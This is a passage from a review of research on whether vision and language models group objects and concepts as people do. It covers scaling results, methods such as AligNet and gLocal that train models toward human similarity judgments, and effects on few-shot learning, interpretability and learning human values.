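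Most such generators learn by adding noise to pictures and predicting how to remove it. Fukiage measured how much worse each model's predictions became when a picture was altered, and compared this with the drop in people's ratings. The correlation reached 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for the other scenes. The five best generators had median correlations of 0.82 and 0.60. Among 12 vision networks that only represent images, the five best had medians of 0.66 and 0.49. The comparison disadvantages these networks, because the distance between two representations measures how much a picture has changed but not whether it has changed for the worse.

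Larger generators generally matched people's judgments better. The clearest case is the JiT family, whose models were all trained only on ImageNet, so differences in data can't explain why the larger ones did better. For surface reflections, however, larger generators reacted more strongly to errors but agreed no better with people about which errors looked worst. These results are only indirect evidence about concepts, because naturalness ratings don't test categories or similarity. They do show that the effect of size can differ between judgments, even among the same models.

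### Seventy-seven language models

The broadest survey of object concepts in language models is by Studdiford and colleagues, who tested 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters on 128 THINGS concepts. Each question named one object and asked which of two others was more similar to it. The researchers used each model's 35,000 answers to make a map with 30 dimensions, then rotated, shifted and scaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the human map that the model's map reproduces.

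The table shows how each main property related to that score, first on its own and then in a regression that included all of them.

| Property | On its own | With the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Higher scores | Strongest positive effect |
| Width of the representation | 0.54 | Positive |
| Number of attention heads | 0.52 | Negative |
| Number of parameters | 0.45 | No clear effect |
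| Number of layers | 0.41 | No clear effect |
| Longest text the model can take | 0.35 | Positive |
| Amount of training text | 0.33 | No clear effect |
| Training on images | No clear effect | Negative |

Larger models were more human-like on average, but size explained nothing beyond what the other properties explained. Size may still matter, because the number of parameters in a transformer grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width, so a regression that already includes width has accounted for much of what makes a model large. The properties also tend to go together, which may be why attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, have a positive effect in one column and a negative one in the other, though Studdiford and colleagues found only low to moderate overlap between the properties. They also stress that their evidence is correlational.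 The survey included few models trained on images, so the result for those models is especially uncertain.

Comparing models from the same family makes the pattern clearer. In this table, B stands for billion parameters and M for million.

| Model | R² before instruction tuning | R² after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 0.46 |
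| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Among the tuned Gemma models, the score rises sharply between 270 million and 4 billion parameters and then barely changes, although the largest model is nearly seven times the size of the 4-billion-parameter model. Among the untuned Gemma models, size makes little difference to the score.

Instruction tuning may have mainly improved the models' ability to answer the question, rather than changed their concepts. An untuned model only continues a text. If it often picks an option for an irrelevant reason, such as the option's position, its map will be mostly noise. The untuned Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.10, while its predecessor of the same size scored 0.29, and it seems unlikely that the newer model's concepts of objects were that much worse. Ningyu Xu and colleagues also found well-organized categories in the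 activations of an untuned Llama model. However, tuning also raised scores on a set of 213 emotion words, so its effect is not limited to questions about objects.

For a few models, the researchers could compare scores after different stages of instruction tuning. In OLMo 2 13B, the first stage, training to imitate good responses, raised the score from 0.30 to 0.39. Training on people's preferences between responses and then on problems with checkable answers added only 0.02. In the 7B version, the last stage lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.24. This is only one model, but it shows that training for ability can make a model's answers less human-like.

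More capable models generally scored higher on human alignment. Alignment scores correlated at 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult and varied tasks, and at 0.71 with MMLU. They also correlated at 0.68 with a test of following instructions, which again suggests that some of the differences in alignment come from how well models handle the prompt. The correlation was only 0.36 for a test of reasoning through long stories.

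Two further results count against a simple link between capability and human-like concepts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, but several open models with much lower scores matched the human map better. FastText, a far smaller model, also did notably well. It doesn't need a prompt, so a misinterpreted question can't lower its score. Its result suggests that much of the human map follows from which words occur together.

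Even the best open model, Qwen2.5 14B, reached only 0.49. Some of the shortfall may have little to do with concepts, because the models read only words, like ChatGPT-3.5 in Du's experiment, while people had seen photographs. Some names, such as "bow", also have several meanings, and the models did worse on these.

Studdiford and colleagues found better agreement within furniture and containers than within animals and food, roughly the reverse of what Muttenthaler and colleagues found for vision models. But Muttenthaler and colleagues mostly tested whether a model groups foods together, while Studdiford and colleagues tested whether it arranges the foods as people do. The numbers of items may also explain part of the difference. Studdiford and colleagues used 7 containers and 10 pieces of furniture, but 20 animals and 31 foods, and it is easier to rotate a few points into place than many.

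### Which word ratings improve

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) compared how 20 people and five models rated 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten dimensions, such as how strongly a word relates to space, movement, social life or causes. The models were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Models later in this list agreed better with people on eight of the dimensions, but there was no reliable trend for emotion or animacy.

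The order is based on outside estimates of size, and the researchers treat it only as a rough guide to capability. Their statistical tests used 100 pairs of a person and a model but only five models, so the evidence for a general trend is weaker than the tests suggest. A flat trend for emotion could mean that larger models are failing to learn what people mean by emotion, or that GPT-3.5 already rated it about as well as its successors could. There is at least some sign of a real difference for animacy, which the models separated from the other dimensions more sharply than people did.

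### Why the surveys disagree

Studies disagree partly because they test different ranges of model size. In Gemma 3, nearly all the improvement came before 4 billion parameters. In the word ratings, each of the four later models had a more human-like overall structure than GPT-3.5. Size will therefore appear to matter more in a survey that includes very weak models than in one that starts with models already able to do the task. Size may matter even less for rough categories, where BERT-large did as well as models a hundred times larger.

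The effect of size also depends on how concepts are measured. Muttenthaler and colleagues found no effect when they read representations directly, while Studdiford and colleagues found one when they asked models questions. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) used both methods on THINGS photographs, reading the representations of 15 vision networks and putting questions to 30 vision-language models. CLIP was the best of the vision networks. None of the seven open vision-language models did better than guessing, although at least one of them uses CLIP to process its images. Ten of the 23 commercial models beat CLIP. Models' answers can therefore improve because the models make better use of a human-like structure that smaller models already contain.

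This isn't the whole explanation, since Christiansen and colleagues read word vectors directly and still found that larger language models were closer to Wikidata. When researchers compare activations, the width of a representation can also affect the score. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) cites a correction for width and choice of layer that removed most of the growth in overall similarity between models.

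Models may have stopped improving on easy triplets, and perhaps on ratings of emotion, because they had already reached the human ceiling. That can't explain the overall results on THINGS, where unadjusted vision models averaged 43% in Avitan and Golan's comparison, far below the noise ceiling.

### Models released in 2026

The widest comparison with recent models, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026 the questions that people had answered in 258 experiments. Concept learning was only one of the topics, which also included physical and moral judgments, guesses about other people's thoughts and other everyday reasoning. *CogGym* measured how much of the variation in people's average answers a model's average answers explained.

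| Material | Best model | Agreement between halves of the human group |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 59% | 93% |
| Images | 58% | 95% |
| Video | 43% | 92% |

Larger and newer models agreed better with people, but this agreement improved much more slowly than their results in mathematics and programming. The average also doesn't show how much answers varied. A model gave similar answers when the researchers asked it the same question several times, while people often disagreed with each other.

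Athreya and Malladi tested several commercial models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Besides the odd-one-out task, they tested all 45 models on 80 silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four models recognized more silhouettes than the ten people in an earlier experiment. Only four of those 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, shared people's errors as much as people shared one another's. The other 30 typically reached 78% of that level.

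Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on the others. The rankings of the 45 models on different tasks correlated at only 0.15 to 0.62. Although GPT-5-Nano was the smallest of the commercial models, it beat every vision network at choosing the odd one out among both objects and colours.

None of this shows a general fall in agreement as models become more capable. GPT-5.4's result could be an early sign of one, but it is a single score on a test that fastText does well on. There don't seem to be any published tests of this kind on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. If agreement falls once models pass human level, as Olah suggested, the drop would most likely appear in these more capable models.

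## Training models toward human similarity judgments

Making vision models larger or more accurate does little to make them group objects as people do, so researchers have tried training them directly on human similarity judgments. The methods range from adding one matrix to a trained network to adjusting every weight. The amount of adjustment a model needs also gives some idea of how much human-like structure it had already learned.

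Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, explain why ordinary training leaves room for improvement. A classifier must separate tabby cats from every other class, but it isn't rewarded for placing them closer to other cats than to raccoons. Training on captioned pictures pushes unrelated images apart, but once they are far apart, their exact positions hardly affect the objective. Both methods therefore control which images end up close together much better than how the resulting groups are arranged.

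### A matrix fitted to human choices

Peterson and colleagues stretched or shrank each of VGG's features separately. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a full square matrix W, which can also mix features, and left the network itself unchanged. The similarity of images i and j becomes the dot product of their transformed vectors, Wxᵢ and Wxⱼ. A program then looks for the matrix that minimizes

−(average of log P(human choice)) + λ·‖W‖²

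P is the softmax probability of the choice a person made, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large entries. The penalty makes it harder for the matrix to fit chance patterns in the training data.

Suppose a network represents each picture by two numbers, one for a green, leafy texture and one for being an animal. A lizard is (3, 1), a leaf is (3, 0) and a dog is (0, 1). The dot product is 9 for lizard and leaf, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for leaf and dog, so the network picks the dog as the odd one out. If W multiplies the first number by 0.2 and the second by 3, the dot product becomes 0.36 for lizard and leaf and 9 for lizard and dog, and stays 0 for leaf and dog. The network then picks the leaf, as most people would.

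A matrix fitted to THINGS also improved agreement with two datasets that were not used in the fitting, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen. For one version of CLIP, the correlation with people rose from 0.36 to 0.73 on one dataset and to 0.64 on the other. The matrix must therefore capture more than people's habits in odd-one-out tasks. In most models, similar fitting could also recover the dimensions that matter most in people's choices, with an R² above 0.7.

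The original models may still have differed in how human-like they were. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that flexible mappings can hide important differences between systems, as they did in Avitan and Golan's simulations.

### Rearranging the groups but keeping the neighbours

The plain matrix has the serious side effect of shrinking differences between objects of the same kind. In the example above, a brown lizard at (1, 1) starts 2 units from the green one but is only 0.4 units away after the transformation. THINGS judgments mostly compare different kinds of object, so matching them depends little on differences between lizards, and the penalty pushes weights that don't improve the match towards zero. In a CLIP model, only 12.2% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbour after the transformation.

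Muttenthaler and colleagues developed a method called gLocal to prevent this. It minimizes

(1 − α)·L_human + α·L_local + λ·‖W − mI‖²

L_human is the human-choice term from the earlier formula. The last term now pulls W towards mI instead of zero. Multiplying by mI scales every number by m, which leaves the arrangement of the images unchanged, so directions that don't affect human choices tend to be kept. L_local preserves neighbours more directly. For each ImageNet photograph, a softmax turns its similarities to all the others into probabilities, which are highest for its closest neighbours, and L_local grows if the transformation changes those probabilities. The weight α sets the balance between matching human choices and preserving neighbours.

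With gLocal, 76.3% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour. The next table shows the results for one large CLIP model. The last two rows are averages over several tests.

| | Original | Plain matrix | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same odd one out as people (THINGS) | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Classifying images from five examples per category | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Score for detecting unusual images | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

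Keeping the neighbours barely reduced agreement with people. The plain matrix greatly reduced accuracy at learning from a few examples, though it didn't harm performance on every task. With five examples, gLocal's largest gain was from 65.3% to 71.9%, on a test with 13 broad categories where the test pictures showed kinds of things missing from the examples.

As a control, the researchers replaced the human answers with answers that people had not chosen. The transformation then either changed nothing or made the model much worse at other tasks, so the improvement depended on what people had chosen. But gLocal did not consistently improve models trained only on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these models may lack the concepts people use to organize objects, in which case no matrix could recover them.

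### AligNet

A heavier method changes the network itself. The obvious way is to train all its weights on the THINGS judgments, but these cover only 1,854 photographs, and a network with tens of millions of weights can fit them without learning anything general. When Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tried this with two models, it usually made them worse at recognizing ImageNet categories from a single example. Their method, AligNet, which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, uses the human judgments to train a teacher and then has the teacher label far more photographs:

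1. The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. The researchers fit a matrix to it using THINGS, which raises its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. They fit the matrix to VICE's estimates of how likely people are to give each of the three answers, so the teacher also learns which triplets are close calls.
2. The teacher represents about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and k-means sorts them into clusters.
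3. A program draws 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
4. For each triplet, the teacher turns its three similarities into three probabilities, called a soft label.
5. Other models, the students, adjust all their weights to reproduce these probabilities. A penalty discourages them from moving far from their original weights.

In the last step, the training program measures each student's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over the three answers, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.18. If the student's probabilities change to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence falls to 0.02. The student initially has two answers tied for most likely, and after the change it agrees with the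 teacher on the most likely answer. The divergence also falls as the student's confidence in that answer gets closer to the teacher's.

### Agreement at three levels

The researchers collected a new dataset called Levels to test the student models. It contains odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model scores a point if it matches the majority's choice.

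| | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models before AligNet | 36.09–57.38% | 46.04–62.92% | 70.37–93.67% |
| Models after AligNet | 65.70–68.56% | 58.93–62.92% | 93.09–94.24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro | 55.0% and 61.3% | 58.8% and 61.3% | 89.2% and 89.9% |
| One person against the others | 61.92% | 65.92% | 89.21% |

AligNet helped most on coarse triplets, where ordinary training gives the least guidance. It helped less on fine ones, and one model, DINOv1, scored 62.92% on them both before and after. Google's Gemini models, which answered questions about the pictures, did about as well as the better vision models did before AligNet, or slightly better.

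On two of the levels, the aligned models agreed with the majority more often than people did. A model can do this without being more human-like than people, because the human figure compares one person with the majority of the other four, and individual answers vary. If 70% of people would remove the first picture of a triplet and 30% the second, a model that always removes the first would match the majority of five people 84% of the time. One person would match the majority of the other four only about 61% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. The human figure is therefore not a noise ceiling like the one for THINGS, and a model at 68% could be well below the best possible score.

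Before AligNet, the smallest of three ImageNet classifiers of the same design unexpectedly agreed with people best on coarse triplets (40.1%), and the largest agreed worst (35.5%, a figure from the paper's supplement that is just below the range in the table). After AligNet, the order reversed, and the smallest reached 67.1% and the largest 68.6%. The larger models could evidently make better use of information about human similarity, even though they had not learned it from ordinary training.

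The students also became uncertain about more of the triplets that people were uncertain about. The researchers used response times as a rough measure of human uncertainty. People took a median of 3.25 seconds for coarse triplets and 2.04 seconds for class-boundary ones. Before AligNet, the models' uncertainty about coarse triplets was almost unrelated to people's response times, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.18. Afterwards, the correlations were about 0.4 to 0.5.

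AligNet also helped with tasks that don't involve similarity judgments. When models had to learn categories from one example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. But the SigLIP models got slightly worse at recognizing corrupted pictures and artistic versions of objects.

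### Human structure or the teacher's?

A teacher model, not people, judged the 10 million triplets used to train the students. It had extended human choices about 1,854 photographs to more than a million others, so the students could have learned mostly about SigLIP, the model the teacher was built on.

Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not been fitted to human choices. For ViT-B, an ImageNet classifier, this teacher raised agreement with people on coarse triplets from 36% to 56%, and the human-aligned teacher raised it to 68%. More than half of that improvement therefore didn't need the human judgments. DINOv2 started out much closer to people, but its agreement fell from 57% to 49% with the unaligned teacher and rose to 69% with the aligned one.

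The choice of teacher mattered much less for learning from one example. The researchers attribute most of that improvement to the teacher model and the training method, and say the human data added a small but consistent benefit.

They also looked for pictures on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most, chose 200 pairs that each showed two things of the same category, and asked 49 people how similar the pictures were in meaning. The similarities in the version with the human-aligned teacher correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings, and those in the other version at −0.12. One pair showed two golf carts in different styles or colours, and the human-aligned version treated them as much more alike than the other version did. This is good evidence that the human choices changed what the student learned, even within categories that the THINGS judgments don't subdivide. However, people were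 told to ignore superficial visual features, so the test favoured whichever model did the same, even though people also use colour and shape when they make free odd-one-out choices.

All the students scored higher than the aligned teacher on fine triplets, though one did so by less than a tenth of a point, so they weren't simple copies of it. They probably kept some of their own finer distinctions, which the penalty on changing weights was meant to protect.

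Still, the method also passes on the teacher's mistakes, and its benefit was uneven. On Peterson's older similarity ratings, AligNet clearly helped with animals and cars, but not with fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suggest this is because THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and cars. More labels from the same teacher can't fill such gaps, because they add no new human judgments. Nor can they capture differences between people or the effects of context, which neither the teacher nor the students account for.

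### Other kinds of human judgment

Similarity choices show which things people group together, but not what they look at when they recognize something. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used data from ClickMe, an online game. Players marked the parts of a picture that they thought would help a partner recognize the object, and the game gradually revealed those parts to the partner. The players' combined clicks produced importance maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures.

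To make a similar map for a network, the researchers calculated how strongly a tiny change to each pixel would affect the network's output. The best of 84 networks matched the human maps only 38% as well as people matched each other, and networks more accurate than that one generally matched less well. The most accurate network, which scored 85.8% on ImageNet, reached 22%. People mostly marked parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings.

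Fel and colleagues then trained networks both to name the object, as in ordinary training, and to make their maps resemble the human one at several resolutions. For a vision transformer, this "harmonization" raised the match from 28.7% to 72.6% and also improved ImageNet accuracy by about 4%. In a separate experiment, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal. Harmonized networks behaved more like people on this task too, although harmonization had not trained them on it.

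The maps record human vision imperfectly. The players' partner in ClickMe was a network, VGG-16, so they may have learned what helped VGG-16. People also tend to click near the middle, and a single average of the human maps matched new human maps at least as well as half of the 84 networks did. Looking at the same places also doesn't guarantee having the same concepts. Two people can both look at a penguin's beak and disagree about whether the penguin is more like a robin or a seal. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which uses the Levels data, therefore measures agreement on image regions, coarse similarity and fine similarity separately. Fel and colleagues expected harmonization to improve predictions of similarity judgments too, but they didn't test this.

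Another kind of training uses judgments of how alike two pictures look. The NIGHTS dataset has about 20,000 triplets, each made up of a reference picture and two computer-generated variations of it. People chose which variation looked more like the reference. All three pictures show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, shape or colour. DreamSim, a method Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts vision models to match these choices.

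*Beginning with You* (2025) uses the same data at the start of training, before a CLIP-type model sees any captions. It penalizes the model unless the variation that people chose is closer to the reference than the other variation by at least 0.05. The penalty equals the shortfall, so it is 0.03 if the chosen variation is only 0.02 closer, and 0.09 if it is 0.04 farther away.

Models trained on these choices also got better at counting objects, finding a particular object in other pictures and outlining objects, according to a 2024 study by Sundaram and colleagues summarized in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025). All three tasks depend on layout and shape, which vary among the images in NIGHTS. The broad comparisons in THINGS, by contrast, helped AligNet's student models most with broad categories.

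Training a model on one kind of human judgment can also make it match people less well on another. After AligNet training, DINOv1 agreed slightly less with people about distortions of small image patches, but much more about coarse categories. Researchers who call a model "more human-like" should therefore specify which human judgments it now matches better.

### Changing the similarity function

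All these methods change where images lie in a model's space but still compare them by distance, cosine or dot product. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) changes the comparison by building Tversky's contrast model into a network.

Tversky treated objects as sets of features, and a feature is either in a set or not, but ordinary training needs quantities that it can adjust gradually. In the new method, each feature is also a vector that the network learns. An object has a feature if the dot product of their vectors is positive, and a larger product means more of the feature. Suppose object a has features in the amounts 2, 1 and 0, and object b has them in the amounts 1, 0 and 3. If the network measures a shared feature by the smaller of the two amounts, the objects share 1 unit. Object a has 1 unit of a feature that b lacks, and b has 3 units of one that a lacks.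 With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of a to b is 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, while that of b to a is 1 − 1.5 − 0.1 = −0.6.

The researchers replaced the final layer of a ResNet-50 with this, so the network compared each picture with a learned prototype of each category. On pictures of North American birds, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 44.9% when the rest of the network stayed fixed, but only from 83.6% to 83.7% when the whole network was trained. The new layer also had more parameters than the old one. In the small language model GPT-2, trained from scratch on a small collection of text, similar changes improved word prediction while using about a third fewer parameters. When training started from OpenAI's trained weights, however, the ordinary version did best.

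Trained networks of this kind gave more weight to the distinctive features of the input than to those of the prototype (α was larger than β), in line with Tversky's explanation of why human similarity judgments are asymmetric. But Doumbouya and colleagues tested recognition and word prediction, not agreement with human similarity judgments, so their results don't show whether the networks' asymmetries match people's.

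### Recoverable, but not reached by default

The AligNet experiments also included fitting a matrix to each student model without changing the model's weights. Comparing the results with those of full AligNet training gives a rough idea of how much of the human arrangement each model already contained. The table shows agreement on coarse triplets.

| Model | Original training | Before | Matrix only | AligNet |
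|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, with labels | 36.1% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| DINOv1 | ImageNet, without labels | 52.4% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| CapPa | Large collection, writing captions | 43.0% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP | Large collection, matching captions | 46.9% | 68.2% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | Larger collection, without labels | 57.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |

For the three models trained on broader collections, a matrix added nearly as many points as AligNet did. Their representations already contained the information needed to match human judgments but were not organized by it. For the two trained only on ImageNet, the matrix added about 5 points and AligNet added much more. AligNet must have either brought out information in these two models that a matrix can't extract or added information from the teacher. It seems likely that it added information to ViT-B, since even the unaligned teacher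 helped that model a lot.

This supports a weak form of the natural abstraction hypothesis. DINOv2 learned without captions or labels, yet its representations contained most of the information needed to sort broad categories as people do. The stronger claim that capable learners will organize the world as people do without help doesn't fit these models. AligNet made the students' representations much more similar to one another, but this doesn't support the stronger claim because the students all learned from the same teacher.

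It is less clear why the models had not learned the human arrangement on their own. For models trained on captions, Muttenthaler and colleagues offer two explanations in their work on gLocal. The captions may not contain enough information about how broad categories relate, or they may contain it, but the training objective, which mainly rewards correct neighbours, does not use it. If the second explanation is right, a better objective might produce a more human-like arrangement from the same pictures and captions, without any similarity judgments.

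## What human-like representations change: generalization, interpretability and learning values

Researchers who train models to better match human judgments usually hope the models will also learn new categories from fewer examples, be easier for people to understand, and learn people's values more safely. The evidence is stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

### Learning from a few examples

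Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out how the match between a model's representations and people's should affect learning from a few labelled examples. They imagine a teacher who sees a new object and a student who doesn't. The teacher can only answer questions such as "is it more like the cat or the car?", and the student uses the answers to place the object among familiar ones. If the teacher and student represent the familiar objects differently, some answers will mislead the student.

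Let ε be the share of comparisons on which teacher and student disagree. Each answer then provides at most this many bits of useful information:

C = 1 + ε·log₂ε + (1 − ε)·log₂(1 − ε)

When the student and teacher agree perfectly, C is 1. If they disagree on 10% of comparisons, C is 0.53 and the student needs about 1.9 answers for each useful bit. At 30% the student needs about 8.4, and at 50% the answers give the student no information. Above 50%, C rises again, because a student who knows that 90% of the answers are wrong can reverse them all and do as well as one who disagrees on 10%. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst learning at 50% disagreement.

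Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using the similarity ratings that Peterson's group had collected. When given 1 to 80 examples per category, the models that agreed most with people learned best, and those that agreed least did better than those in the middle. Agreement predicted about 20% of the variation in accuracy after one example. The pattern was similar on unusual images. Each column of the table gives the average accuracy of five models.

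| Images | Highest agreement | Average agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that models tend to misclassify | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Artistic versions of objects | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These averages exaggerate the effect, because the groups may also differ in general ability. After a correction for accuracy on ordinary photographs, these scores correlated with a model's distance from average agreement at only 0.15 to 0.24.

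The theory also explains the left side of the U less well than it seems to. It predicts the worst performance at 50% disagreement, but in the test the worst performance came at the average for the 491 models. An ordinary vision model is unlikely to disagree with people much more often than chance, so the least aligned models probably weren't giving reversed answers. A simpler explanation is that a representation can separate categories well without arranging them as people do. The researchers fitted a small classifier on top of each model to learn the new categories, and this classifier can give more weight to whichever features help. Models from the BEiT family, for example, had very low agreement with people but learned well from few examples.

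Experiments that change a model's agreement with people are better evidence of that agreement's effects than comparisons of finished models. The mixed results of AligNet and the plain matrix suggest that more agreement helps when the model keeps its other useful distinctions. The benefit also depends on the type of image. In the 491-model comparison, it was weaker for pictures of clothing than for ordinary photographs, and weakest for handwritten digits.

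### Whether people can understand a model's features

A model that groups things as people do might also be easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested six vision transformers, using sparse autoencoders to split their activations into features. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, heatmaps of where it responded, and an artificial image designed to activate it. In one task they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond, and in the other they described the feature in their own words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

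| Model | Score for clicks (chance is 50) | Similarity of different people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.52 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.49 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.43 |

Models that performed better on visual tasks did not tend to have clearer features. The score for clicks correlated at −0.48 with accuracy at classifying photographs and at −0.54 with accuracy at outlining objects, though neither correlation was statistically significant. The score did correlate with agreement on the broad comparisons in THINGS (0.84), but not with agreement on fine visual similarity. Its best predictor was how tightly a feature's response was concentrated in one part of the image (0.91). People's confidence was a poor guide to clarity, since they were most confident when describing the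 features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicks.

Six models are very few to base such conclusions on. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 in either direction to be significant, so −0.48 could reflect no relation or a real trade-off between performance and clarity. The researchers also tested more than 20 correlations, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

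The result for human similarity is also hard to reconcile with earlier findings. The correlation on the coarse triplets of the Levels dataset was 0.71, which was not significant. It could be that high only if ViT-B agreed with people more than DINOv2 did. In the AligNet experiments, however, DINOv2 initially agreed with people far more than a ViT-B trained on ImageNet did. The two groups may have used different versions of the models or read different layers. The link remains only suggestive until someone trains a model toward human judgments and finds that its features become clearer.

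### Inferring what someone wants

The argument about values concerns how programs infer a person's goals from behaviour. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for goals that would make the person's actions sensible. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that actions depend on how the person understands the situation as well as what they want. If someone stands in a bike lane without noticing it, a program that doesn't account for this may conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

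In the main example, a woman prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she thinks of every building as an obstacle. So she buys her coffee at the restaurant, and a naive observer concludes that she prefers it.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose she goes to her favourite place 95% of the time if she thinks she can reach it. An observer sees her make three trips in different parts of town. On one trip the bakery is open to the street, and she goes there. On the other two it is inside a courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the unlocked buildings compares 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 for "prefers the bakery" with 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 for "prefers the restaurant", and is 95% sure that she prefers the restaurant. Another observer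 thinks she is equally likely to know or not know about them. If she doesn't know and prefers the bakery, the probability of these three choices is 0.95³. This observer is about 90% sure that she prefers the bakery.

Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. In the difficult case, the program that inferred only preferences gave wrong answers with high confidence, while the one that inferred preferences and understanding together was right. They asked 100 people to judge the same paths. In the difficult case, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier ones. People's judgments correlated at 0.970 with those of the program that inferred both and at 0.757 with those of the preference-only program, though each correlation is based on four cases. The instructions told participants that some walkers might not notice the shortcuts, so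 the experiment doesn't show that people would consider this possibility unprompted.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) claim in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can align their values. The maze experiment supports the narrower claim that a system needs a model of the person's understanding. The successful program knew about the shortcuts and the walker didn't, so it modeled her understanding using two possibilities the researchers had given it in advance. A system could have such a model even if its own representations were arranged quite differently from a person's.

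Even with the right concepts, a model may not learn human values correctly. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning reduces values to a single scale of better and worse, which loses the hierarchy in which some values depend on others.

### Learning values from feedback

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested more directly whether human-like similarities help a system learn values. They collected people's ratings of 50 actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver or stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, on ten scales including morality, fairness and honesty. A simple learning program, or agent, repeatedly chose one of ten actions and received a score based on that action's average rating. It used a table of similarities between the actions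 to guess the scores of actions it hadn't tried. If stealing scored badly, for example, it would avoid actions the table listed as similar.

The tables came from 20 language models, and their correlations with people's similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Each agent learned from 25 of the actions over 1,000 choices, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The next table shows how the human-likeness of the similarities correlated with the results for five of the ten scales. A "bad" choice is one that people rated below 50 out of 100.

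| Scale | Average score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

More human-like similarities clearly helped agents with new actions on every scale except difficulty, which depends more on the individual. On four scales, including morality and compassion, agents with more human-like similarities made more bad choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents chose more actions just below the cutoff but far fewer severely bad ones, so their learning was still safer if severity matters more than the number of bad choices.

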